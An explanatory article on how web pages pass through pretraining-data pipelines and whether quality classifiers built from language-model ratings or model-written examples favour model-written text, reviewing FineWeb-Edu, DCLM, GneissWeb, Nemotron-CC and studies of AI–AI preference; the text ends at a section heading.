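# Do quality classifiers trained on language model judgments favour model-written explanations in pretraining data?

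## How does a web page get into a pretraining corpus?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a large language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Most of the text in open pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation has been adding to since 2007. The archive contains menus, adverts, spam and many pages repeated dozens of times, so developers apply a series of filters and train on the small part that remains.

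One of these filters is the quality classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run. It scores every page, and only high-scoring pages enter the corpus. Several developers have trained such classifiers using a much larger language model. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that chose text for Llama 3, according to a passage quoted in *FineWeb*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. Hugging Face trained its own classifier on the ratings of a Llama 3 model. Language models may overrate prose that language models wrote. If they do, a filter that imitates their ratings would keep too much of it, including clear explanations of dangerous subjects that a separate filter should have caught.

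Following one page from the crawl to the corpus helps show where such a preference could act. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step.

### From the crawl to clean text

Before a page can enter a corpus, such as a university's explanation of how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, a crawler has to reach it. Common Crawl's crawler visits pages roughly in order of how central they are in the web's network of links, and it keeps out of sites whose owners forbid it. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot collected over sixteen days, containing 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million had addresses that no earlier run had visited. More than three quarters of the captures were therefore return visits, and a page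 that stays online for ten years can be archived many times.

The crawler stores raw HTML, so the next step is to extract the text without the navigation bars and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but it keeps a lot of this clutter. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of small models that differed only in their data, one on Common Crawl's plain text and the other on text that an extraction library had pulled from the raw pages. The model trained on the library's text did clearly better, although its dataset was smaller. Ettinger and colleagues also extracted text from the raw pages, and got 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. Most of those snapshots predate ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, so only the later ones can contain much model-written text (text that a language model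 generated or substantially rewrote).

The table shows what happened to the pool after that. The percentages for the rules and the language filter are shares of the original pool, while those for deduplication are shares of what was left at that point.

| Step in Olmo 3's web pipeline | Share removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 snapshots | – | 252.6 billion |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 0.9% | |
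| Pages too short or too long | 40.4% | |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | |
| Removal of junk lines | 2.8% | |
| English filter | 2.4% | |
| Rules on suspect sentences | 3.7% | 38.7 billion |
| Exact duplicates | 67% | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | 23% | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring | none | 9.7 billion |

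Ettinger and colleagues write in their appendix that the heuristic steps remove 76% of the pool, but their breakdown shows that this figure covers only the address, length, symbol and repetition filters. The line edits and sentence rules remove another 6.4% and the English filter 2.4%, for a total of about 85%. Each step's share also depends on the order of the steps. The English filter removed only 2.4% because it ran late, after other rules had already removed most of the non-English pages, so its share doesn't measure how much of the web is in English.

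All of these rules concern the form of a page. One of them deletes lines with phrases like "items in cart" and drops the page if nothing remains. Another drops any page with fewer than five sentences, or with a fifth or more of its sentences looking suspect, for instance because they are full of capitalised words. The language filter is a lightweight statistical classifier that drops a page if it estimates the probability that the page is in English at below 0.65. The page on antibiotics should pass all of these filters easily. A fluent article by a language model should too, because it has ordinary sentences and little literal repetition, though this is inferred from the rules, not measured. Pages dense with formulas are more likely to be dropped, and some developers treat technical text separately for that reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes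 special curation to preserve science, mathematics and code.

Deduplication cuts the remaining pool by another three quarters. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document's text and keeping one document per hash. They then grouped pages that share about 80% of their short word sequences and kept only the most recently crawled page in each group. Finally, they removed long passages that recur across the corpus, such as standard footers.

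Developers disagree about whether to deduplicate across snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all their snapshots against one another and found that the resulting models hardly improved. In one of the oldest snapshots, the surviving text was full of adverts and keyword lists and was worse than the text they had removed, apparently because good pages get copied and crawled repeatedly. They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately. Ettinger and colleagues accept that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they deduplicated across all snapshots anyway. They planned to repeat the pages with the best classifier scores later, instead of relying on how often pages had been copied on the web. The order of steps also varies. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that exact deduplication reduced its corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and that the address blocklist,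 applied afterwards, reduced it to 39.1 billion.

These methods compare wording. If ten websites each publish a different model-written paraphrase of the same explanation of antibiotic resistance, all ten will probably stay in the corpus, because they share few exact word sequences. Hugging Face notes that methods that compare meaning can matter for synthetic data, but did not use them for FineWeb.

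### Why quality scoring needs a small model

Rules like these leave in many pages that are well formed but nearly worthless, such as product blurbs, press releases and padded advice columns. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another web-data pipeline, reports that rules alone cannot remove text with weak content and that doing so typically requires a model.

Grading every page with a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for every token it reads, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at around a quadrillion operations a second. One H100 would need close to 600,000 hours to grade the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, even at its peak speed, which no real system reaches. Hugging Face therefore used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate only about 500,000 sample pages for educational value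 on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100 hours. Hugging Face kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which removed 92% of the dataset, and called the result FineWeb-Edu.

The annotator model is the large model whose ratings are used to train the classifier, and the educational score is the rating that the classifier predicts. A filter's pass rate for a given kind of page is the fraction of those pages that it keeps. FineWeb-Edu's pass rate for FineWeb as a whole is about 8%, counted in tokens. If the classifier favours model-written text, that text will have a higher pass rate than human-written pages of equal quality on the same subject.

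Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages, rather than to predict an annotator's ratings. The good examples came from four collections: ELI5, which holds explanations by Reddit users; OpenHermes-2.5, which is synthetic; and two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Because some of these examples were written by language models, the classifier could acquire a preference for model-written pages more directly than FineWeb-Edu's, which learned from ratings.

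The classifier removed nothing when it scored the pool. The score took effect later, at the mixing stage. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic by quality. They then decided how many times the model should read a page from its percentile *x* (from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best):

$$f(x) = 0 \text{ for } x < 0.4, \qquad f(x) = C\,(x-0.4)^{p}\,e^{\lambda (x-0.4)} \text{ for } x \ge 0.4$$

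For each topic they solved for *C*, *p* and *λ* so that the curve yields the number of tokens they want from that topic without repeating any quality tier more than seven times. The curve drops the worst 40% of each topic and can repeat the best pages up to that limit. A moderate difference in score changes whether and how often a page appears in training, so counting each document once would understate the effect of any bias.

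Because pages are ranked within topics, the antibiotics page competes with other pages in its own topic, probably health or science, rather than with sports reports. Its topic also affects its chances of selection, since the mix that Ettinger and colleagues arrived at has a far larger share of science and software than the web does. That mix favours technical explanations whoever wrote them, so a rise in the number of model-written technical pages would not by itself prove a preference for model-written prose.

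In the end about 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the training mix, or one for every 80 captures at the start. (The odds for a distinct page are better than that, since so many captures were copies.)

### The hazard filter

A hazard filter removes pages containing knowledge useful for serious harm, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. It estimates a different property from the quality classifier, so a clear lecture on how a dangerous pathogen spreads may deserve a top educational score and still be a page that developers want to exclude.

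Developers therefore build quality filters and safety filters separately. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, covers only proxy knowledge for biological threats. It approves about 90% of documents using a list of blocked terms and sends the rest to a small classifier trained on papers on dual-use biology and on synthetic text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models on the rest. The separation is not always complete. For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content, but its general scoring step also rates "safety", along with qualities like grammar and information density. Some pipelines have no filter for hazardous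 knowledge. The web steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3 include a blocklist for spam and adult sites but nothing aimed at hazardous knowledge, so the antibiotics page would not be checked for it.

A hazard filter's miss rate is the fraction of hazardous pages it fails to remove. If a crawl holds *H* hazardous pages, the filter's miss rate is *m*, and the quality classifier keeps a fraction *q* of the missed pages, then *H* × *m* × *q* hazardous pages reach the corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 such pages and the miss rate is 10%. A quality pass rate of 8% would let in 8 of them, and a rate of 24% would let in 24, with no change to the hazard filter. The classifier's pass rate for the missed pages may differ from its rate for the whole crawl, since a page can escape the hazard filter because of how its author phrased it.

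### The claim in four links

The argument that quality classifiers favour model-written text, and that this matters for safety, needs four things to be true:

1. Language models rate model-written prose above human prose of equal worth.
2. A classifier trained on those ratings picks up the same preference.
3. The filtered corpus therefore holds a larger share of model-written text than it otherwise would.
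4. Hazardous explanations that the hazard filter missed gain by this, because many of them are model-written or read as if they were.

Any of these four can fail, and no study seems to have followed them all through a single corpus. A language model might prefer its own style when it compares two answers but not when it grades a single web page for teaching value, which is what an annotator model does. The ratings might reflect the preference, but the small classifier might not pick it up, because it learns only the coarser patterns in them. Or the small classifier might have a bias that the annotator lacks, in which case a better annotator would not help.

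Higher quality scores also don't necessarily give model-written pages a larger share of the corpus. Model-written pages could score higher than human pages on the same subject and still make up a smaller share after filtering, if most of them are shop listings and search-engine filler that score badly whoever writes them. Model-written explanations of hazardous topics might use standard textbook vocabulary, which a list of blocked terms catches easily. The hazard filter would then remove most of them before their quality scores had any effect.

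## How is an educational-quality classifier made, and where does a language model's judgment enter?

Any preference a small classifier has must come from the ratings or examples its makers trained it on, or from the ready-made parts they built it from. FineWeb-Edu is the easiest recipe to examine because Hugging Face published the prompt, ratings, trained classifier and code.

### From a rubric to a filter

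Penedo and colleagues had Llama rate 460,000 pages drawn at random from a single Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024. That was late enough for the sample to include some model-written pages, but nobody marked which ones.

In the prompt, Penedo and colleagues ask Llama how useful a page would be for teaching primary-school and grade-school pupils. Llama adds up points criterion by criterion, explains the total in up to 100 words and then gives the score. The table paraphrases the criteria and separates what a page must contain from how it must read.

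| Point | Content | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts | No requirement |
| 2 | Material with a bearing on education, possibly superficial or mixed with other matter | No requirement; disorganised or incoherent writing is acceptable |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, possibly incomplete or too advanced | Coherent, like a textbook's introduction or a basic tutorial |
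| 4 | Substantial teaching material at school level, with little that is irrelevant | Clear and consistent, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Detailed reasoning and thorough insight, with nothing complex or off the subject | Easy to follow |

The first two points depend on content alone. Coherence starts to count at the third, and Hugging Face keeps pages that score 3 or more, so the quality of the writing can affect whether a page is kept. No criterion mentions accuracy, originality or the author's knowledge of the subject. Language models reliably produce coherent, well-organised introductions, so their pages could score well even if Llama applied the rubric fairly. High scores caused by the rubric would have the same effect on the corpus as high scores caused by bias in the annotator.

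The rubric limits the scores of technical pages to some extent. Penedo and colleagues aimed it at school level to stop Llama from favouring pages like abstracts of research papers. But under the prompt, a page can still earn the third point if it covers "concepts that are too complex for grade school students", so a clear account of an advanced subject can still pass.

Llama's scores then served as training data for a much simpler model:

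$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

Here *e(x)* is the embedding of page *x*, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Penedo and colleagues computed *e* with Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a text-search model from the company Snowflake. They froze this model, so training changed only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. They fitted these to 410,000 of the ratings and used the other 50,000 to choose the best version, treating Llama's ratings as the truth and using no human ratings. Hugging Face rounds the scores before applying its threshold, so the real cut-off is about 2.5.

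The embedding model can process at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, and Hugging Face's published code cuts off the rest of a longer page. The score of such a page therefore depends only on its opening.

Developers have good reason to use such a filter. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the FineWeb model scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. If the classifier does favour model-written prose, the filter that introduces this preference also improves benchmark scores.

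### How closely the classifier follows Llama

The model card of Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* sets the classifier's scores beside Llama's for 46,867 pages that played no part in training. Penedo and colleagues summarise the agreement as an F1 score of 82% on the decision to keep or reject. (F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that the classifier kept.)

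The counts in the card give a lower figure than the published one for the pages that end up in the corpus. Llama gave 3 or more to 4,339 pages, and the classifier kept 2,679 of them, or 62%. It also kept 834 pages that Llama had rated lower, about a quarter of everything it kept. The resulting F1 is 68% for kept pages and 97% for rejected pages. The average of the two is about 83%, which is probably where the published number comes from.

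In about nine in ten of these disagreements, one score is a 2 and the other is a 3. The top of the scale matters much less, since Llama gave a 5 to only 125 pages and the classifier to only three. The filter therefore mostly separates useful but disorganised pages (a 2) from coherent introductions (a 3). Pages that Llama rated 2 or 3 make up 29% of the sample, so a small systematic shift in score in favour of one style of writing could change whether many pages are kept.

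The errors would be evidence of such a shift only if they fell unevenly on human and model-written pages, and the card does not list them separately for the two groups. Hugging Face does acknowledge there that biases in the annotator can affect the classifier's judgments, and that the classifier may overfit to academic-looking content at the higher scores.

Penedo and colleagues found a similar preference for formal prose when they compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity than the FineWeb model on arXiv research papers (23.4 against 32.3) but higher perplexity on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). On a set of tweets in African-American English, its perplexity was more than double that of the FineWeb model. Some of this difference comes from subject matter, since the classifier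 also favours topics such as education and history over business and entertainment. Model-written explanations also tend to be formal, so they could benefit from this preference even if Llama rates them no differently from formal human prose.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

The other common design trains a classifier without ratings to tell good documents from ordinary web pages, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The best-known example is the classifier that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built for the DCLM dataset in *DataComp-LM*. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. The positive examples were synthetic instructions with answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring Reddit posts from ELI5, two collections that were also used to train Olmo 3's classifier.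 Li, Fang and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of the crawl.

Their classifier uses fastText, a method that learns a vector for each word and word pair, averages the vectors over a document and feeds the average to a simple yes-or-no classifier. It can't follow an argument, but it beat every other filter they tried. With models of 1.4 billion parameters, they scored each filter by its average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0. FastText scored 30.2. AskLLM, in which a language model judges directly whether a document is helpful, scored 28.6. The baseline with rule-based filtering scored 27.5, and a linear classifier on general-purpose embeddings scored 27.2.

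The choice of good examples made a larger difference. In tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, the mixture of OpenHermes and ELI5 reached 41.0. The best conventional reference set, a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit, reached 37.5, and Wikipedia alone reached 35.7. The best set was the one that contained model-written text, but this doesn't show that model authorship was the reason, because the comparison changed the format as well. OpenHermes and ELI5 both consist largely of questions or requests followed by explanatory answers, which suits benchmarks made of questions.

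Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for choosing training data. Like Penedo and colleagues, they measure quality by how well a model performs after training on the data, so human readers' preferences don't influence the design.

IBM's *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models far more heavily. It combines DCLM's classifier with its own fastText classifier, trained on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative documents. The positives include 190,000 documents from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook chapters, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. A larger Mixtral model rated 600,000 web pages for educational quality. The other 10,000 positives came from pages it rated 4 or 5, and the negatives came from pages it rated 2 or lower. Language models therefore wrote 95% of the positives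 and graded every other document in the training set.

GneissWeb, however, is a much looser filter than FineWeb-Edu. Emami Gohari and colleagues combined the classifiers with other tests, including a readability formula that counts words and short words per sentence, and kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. When a filter keeps two thirds of the text, a kind of page can grow to at most 1.5 times its original share, even if every page of that kind passes. The limit is ten times the original share when a filter keeps a tenth of the text.

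In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) changed the annotator but kept almost everything else in Hugging Face's design. They had Mixtral 8x22B and Nvidia's own Nemotron-340B each score the same 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a linear regressor on each set of scores, using the same frozen Arctic embedding. They added DCLM's classifier as a third, sorted all documents into twenty equal bands under each classifier, and gave every document the highest of its three bands.

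Each document takes the highest band that any of the three classifiers gives it, so one classifier's preference has its full effect, whereas an average would dilute it. The size of the combined top band also gives a rough idea of how much the classifiers agree. Each puts 5% of documents in its top band, so the combined band would hold between 5% of the corpus, if all three chose the same documents, and 15%, if their choices didn't overlap. In the finished dataset it holds 12.6% of the tokens taken from the crawl. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts documents and the other tokens, and because Su and colleagues applied extra rules to the lower bands. Even so, the classifiers seem to disagree about most of the best pages, which makes it hard to treat any one of them as a general measure of quality.

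Su and colleagues also stopped applying the usual hand-written rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly, after finding that the rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. They then had a language model rephrase many of the top pages, so a highly rated page can appear in the corpus several times, in a model's words as well as its author's. They describe their aim as a "learned flywheel", in which better data gives better models, which then produce better synthetic text and quality ratings. A shared preference for model-written prose could build up in such a loop, although they did not test for such a preference.

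### Three ways in

With these recipes, a preference for model-written text could enter a classifier in three ways. The annotator may rate such text too highly, the good examples may include it, or the embedding may represent it in a way that the classifier wrongly scores as high quality.

| Recipe | Annotator's scores | Model-written examples | Ready-made embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 | No | Arctic |
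| DCLM | No | OpenHermes 2.5 | No |
| GneissWeb's own classifier | Mixtral, for 10,000 positives and all negatives | Cosmopedia | No |
| Nemotron-CC | Mixtral and Nemotron | Through DCLM's classifier | Arctic, for two of three classifiers |

In FineWeb-Edu the annotator and the embedding work together, and the linear formula shows how. Take a human page *h* and a model-written page *m* with the same content. The difference between their scores is

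$$s(m) - s(h) = w \cdot \big(e(m) - e(h)\big)$$

If the embedding assigned both pages the same numbers, the classifier would score them equally, however much higher Llama rated one of them. If the embedding does register the change of style, the classifier's weights determine how it affects the score. The model-written style could raise the score because Llama overrated model-written pages in the sample, or because the style resembles that of good textbooks, which Llama rated highly for sound reasons. In the second case, the classifier would score the model-written page higher even though Llama, given the full text, rated the two equally.

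Replacing the annotator, as Su and colleagues did, can therefore remove a quirk specific to Llama, but not a preference that other large models share, and it leaves the embedding unchanged. Studies of large models as judges, and of the embedding models used in text search, give some reason to expect a preference for model-written text in both the annotator and the embedding. DCLM's and GneissWeb's fastText classifiers learn their word vectors from the labelled documents, so nearly all their risk of such a preference comes from the choice of examples.

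### What a classifier learns when the good examples are model-written

For classifiers that learn from examples, probability theory gives a fairly exact account of what the score means. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, start from a standard result. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of documents from a good set and from the crawl. Write *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) for the density of page *x* under the good set, meaning roughly how often that set yields such a page, and *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*) for its density under the crawl. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given page *x* came from the good set is

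$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

An ideal classifier outputs this probability. Because *r*/(1 + *r*) increases with *r*, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio *r*. A page can rank high because it is common in the good set or because it is rare in the crawl. A page typical of both gets a middling score, however good it is.

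Nait Saada and colleagues do not apply this to authorship, but it takes only one more assumption. Suppose a share *a* of the good set and a share *b* of the crawl is model-written, and that within each collection authorship is independent of subject. The ratio then splits into one factor for the subject and another for authorship. The authorship factor is *a*/*b* for a model-written page and (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) for a human one. For two pages on the same subject, the model-written page's ratio exceeds the human page's by a factor of

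$$A = \frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

If half of the good set and 2% of the crawl were model-written (invented figures), *A* would be 49. This is roughly an upper limit, because it assumes the classifier can identify the author perfectly. A fastText classifier uses only words and word pairs, so a person who writes in the style of the good examples gets the same benefit as a model. Under the formula, model-written text has an advantage whenever it makes up a larger share of the good set than of the crawl, even if it is no better and nobody preferred it.

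The age of the crawl sample matters for the same reason. If the model-written share of the crawl rose from 2% to 30%, *A* would fall from 49 to about 2.3, but only for a classifier retrained on the newer crawl. Li and colleagues built their pool from Common Crawl data from before 2023, so DCLM itself can contain hardly any ChatGPT-style text, and its classifier mostly selected human-written pages that resemble OpenHermes and ELI5. Su and colleagues later ran the same classifier over snapshots extending into mid-2024, which contained far more model-written text, but the classifier's training examples of ordinary web text still came from the older crawl.

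None of this applies to FineWeb-Edu, which has no good set. A regressor that minimises squared error estimates the average rating Llama would give to pages like *x*, and that average doesn't depend on how common such pages are. If Llama rated model-written and human pages equally, an ideal regressor would too, whether model-written pages made up 1% or 50% of the sample. Rarity alone therefore can't introduce a preference, though the embedding still can, because FineWeb-Edu's linear regressor is far from ideal.

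GneissWeb's own classifier falls in between. The density ratio applies to it, but its negatives are pages that Mixtral rated 2 or lower, so a page scores well if pages like it are common among Mixtral's own writings and rare among those low-rated pages. Olmo 3's classifier is closer to DCLM's because its negatives are ordinary web pages.

### Tests of the density-ratio account

Nait Saada and colleagues trained such classifiers on several good sets, including OpenOrca (answers generated by GPT models), OpenHermes with ELI5, and two collections of web text on general knowledge and mathematics. They embedded pages from RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, scored them with a simple logistic classifier, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring fraction. For most good sets, stricter filtering improved accuracy on easy science questions. With the mathematics set, accuracy dropped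 when the filter became very strict, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

They then measured how well the trained models predicted text from the good set. As filtering became stricter, the prediction error usually fell at first and then rose. Models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted OpenOrca and the general-knowledge set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did. If the filter worked by finding pages that resemble the good set, stricter filtering should have kept lowering the error.

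The density ratio may explain this. Nait Saada and colleagues divided the general-knowledge set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring parts and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring ones, which most resembled the crawl. In effect, the filter also selected within the good set, keeping the text least like ordinary web text. In a mixture like DCLM's, this would favour whichever component is further from the crawl. Reddit posts are common on the web and synthetic instructions were rare before 2023, so OpenHermes may have had more influence than its share of the mixture suggests, though nobody appears to have checked.

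The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds an experiment. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of the crawl and treated that as a new, practically unlimited good set. They then trained a second classifier on this set and kept only the top 1% of what it selected. A model trained on the 20% selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the twice-filtered text reached 53.8%. They conclude that a good set is more useful for filtering than for training, and they advise developers to think of filtering as removing bad data at scale, with no need to find a tiny "golden" subset. That advice fits poorly with their own result, in which the tiny subset gave the higher accuracy. In the lay summary they remain more sceptical, writing that current filters may not measure quality as directly as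 people assume.

The new experiment shows that repeated filtering can improve benchmark results when the first good set is model-written. Nait Saada and colleagues did not measure whether the selected pages were model-written.

All these models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and researchers dispute how far the gains extend to larger training runs. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked much the same at 400 million parameters as at 7 billion. But they enlarged the pool of available text along with the training run, so their models never came close to running out of good pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, the filters that work best at small scale may eventually do worse than no filtering. If so, the largest developers would have a reason to filter more loosely, which would reduce the effect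 of any preference in their classifiers. The density ratio would not change, because it describes the classifier and not the model trained afterwards.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality in a stricter sense. They define one dataset as better than another if training on it gives lower error even on the other's own text. This test ordered the datasets largely as expected when they made artificially bad data by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they compared bands of pages ranked by a classifier trained on OpenOrca. Pages with average scores did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. The researchers take this to mean that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

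One of DCLM's checks suggests how a classifier can mistake a superficial feature for quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Removing the long documents from OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the classifier was also trained on crawl documents of similar length, so that length no longer separated the two groups. Authorship could bias the classifier in the same way, since model-written phrasing is common among the positives in DCLM's training set and almost absent from the negatives.

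## Do language models rate model-written text higher than human writing?

Hugging Face trained its classifier on Llama 3's ratings, so whether the classifier favours model-written explanations depends first on how Llama and similar models rate model-written prose. Researchers have mostly studied this by showing a model two texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a language model, and having it choose. A model annotating pretraining data instead scores one page at a time against a rubric. But because the paired texts have nearly the same content, these experiments are the best way to see whether a preference exists at all.

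### Choosing between two descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive near-identical applications under different names. They collected 109 product listings, 100 research paper abstracts and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people, and had five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write their own version of each. Each of the five then saw a human description beside a model's description of the same item, once in each order, and picked one.

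Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the study's results from its public records, which hold 21,828 valid trials. All five selectors favoured the model-written product listings, choosing GPT-4's over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76%. People who judged the same kind of pairs chose GPT-4's listings 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%. Averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and selector, selectors chose the model's version 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for abstracts.

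An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the controls. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list, so both descriptions used the same facts. For abstracts, the writing model received the whole paper without its abstract. It was also given a length instruction, because it would otherwise have written two or three times as much as the human author. The prompt told the selector to choose a product or a paper, not a piece of writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore interpret the preference as a mistake, with the selector taking the listing's style as evidence about the product.

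The earlier version also tested the chat model of Llama 3 70B, evidently the model that Hugging Face used as its annotator. How often it preferred model-written text depended heavily on which model had written it. Llama 3 chose GPT-4's abstracts over the human ones 82% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only 54% of the time. For product listings, it chose GPT-4's 79% to 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's 59% to 64% of the time, depending on the prompt that produced them.

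This difference matters for FineWeb-Edu because the pages that Llama rated came from a crawl of early 2024. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 at the time, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote much of the model-written text on the web. If so, Llama's preference for the model-written pages in that sample may have been closer to the weaker figures. The age of the models in these experiments also matters less than usual, because they date from the same period as Llama and the pages it rated.

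### A shared taste or a taste for one's own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from other sources. If Laurito and colleagues had found only self-preference, their result would matter little for pretraining data. Llama presumably wrote only a small part of the model-written text on the web, so a Llama annotator that favoured only Llama's prose would not rate most model-written pages any higher. A general preference for model-written text would affect the ratings of all of them.

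Żatuchin separated the two using the fact that the same five models acted as writers and as selectors. Let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be the share of trials in which selector *j* chose the text of writer *i* over the human text. He fitted

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*<sub>i</sub> measures how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every selector, *b*<sub>j</sub> measures how far selector *j* leans towards model-written text in general, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The term *γ* applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures the extra share a model gives its own text. In a complete grid like this one, *γ* equals the average share for a model's own text minus the average share for other models' text.

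| Items | Selector's own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium *γ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

Żatuchin calculated the *p* values by recomputing the premium for all 120 possible ways of assigning each writer its "own" selector. For the three datasets together, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The writer's own model was the selector that most favoured its text in four of the 15 pairings of a writer with a dataset, compared with about three expected by chance.

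The design could have missed a small premium. Żatuchin estimates that it had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, and that it can't distinguish a smaller one from zero. A premium that small would hardly matter for pretraining data. If Llama wrote a tenth of the model-written pages in a crawl (an invented share), a premium of 4.6 points, the top of Żatuchin's 95% interval, would raise the rate at which Llama chose model-written text by less than half a point.

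Many selectors also had a strong habit of picking whichever text came first, or whichever came second. In the runs that recorded position, order alone decided the outcome for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring either kind of text, but it pulls the results towards an even split. If order decides a share *π* of items and the model's text wins a share *c* of the rest, the recorded share is

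$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi + (1-\pi)\,c$$

With *π* at 0.4, a selector that picked the model's text in 80% of the cases it decided on content would pick it in 68% of all cases. The averages for abstracts and films may therefore understate the preference. Position didn't seem to hide an extra preference for a selector's own text. The difference between its own text and the rest was about the same with and without the items decided by order, though Żatuchin could check this in only four rows of the grid.

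Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on his business. Clients would find it more convenient to use one model-friendly style for every system than five different ones. His figures all come from Laurito and colleagues' public counts, so others can check them, and his result agrees with other work he reviews. In *What Generative Search Engines Like* (2026), Wu, Zhong and colleagues inferred rules for which web content AI search engines favour, and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of them.

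The one comparable grid that Żatuchin found gives a different result. Tan and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and the own-model premium was 0.148. But a model's own passage repeats claims the model would already make, so that design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of agreement. Agreement could also affect annotation, because Llama may judge a page sounder when it repeats what language models usually say about the subject, whoever wrote it.

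### Recognition, familiarity and labels

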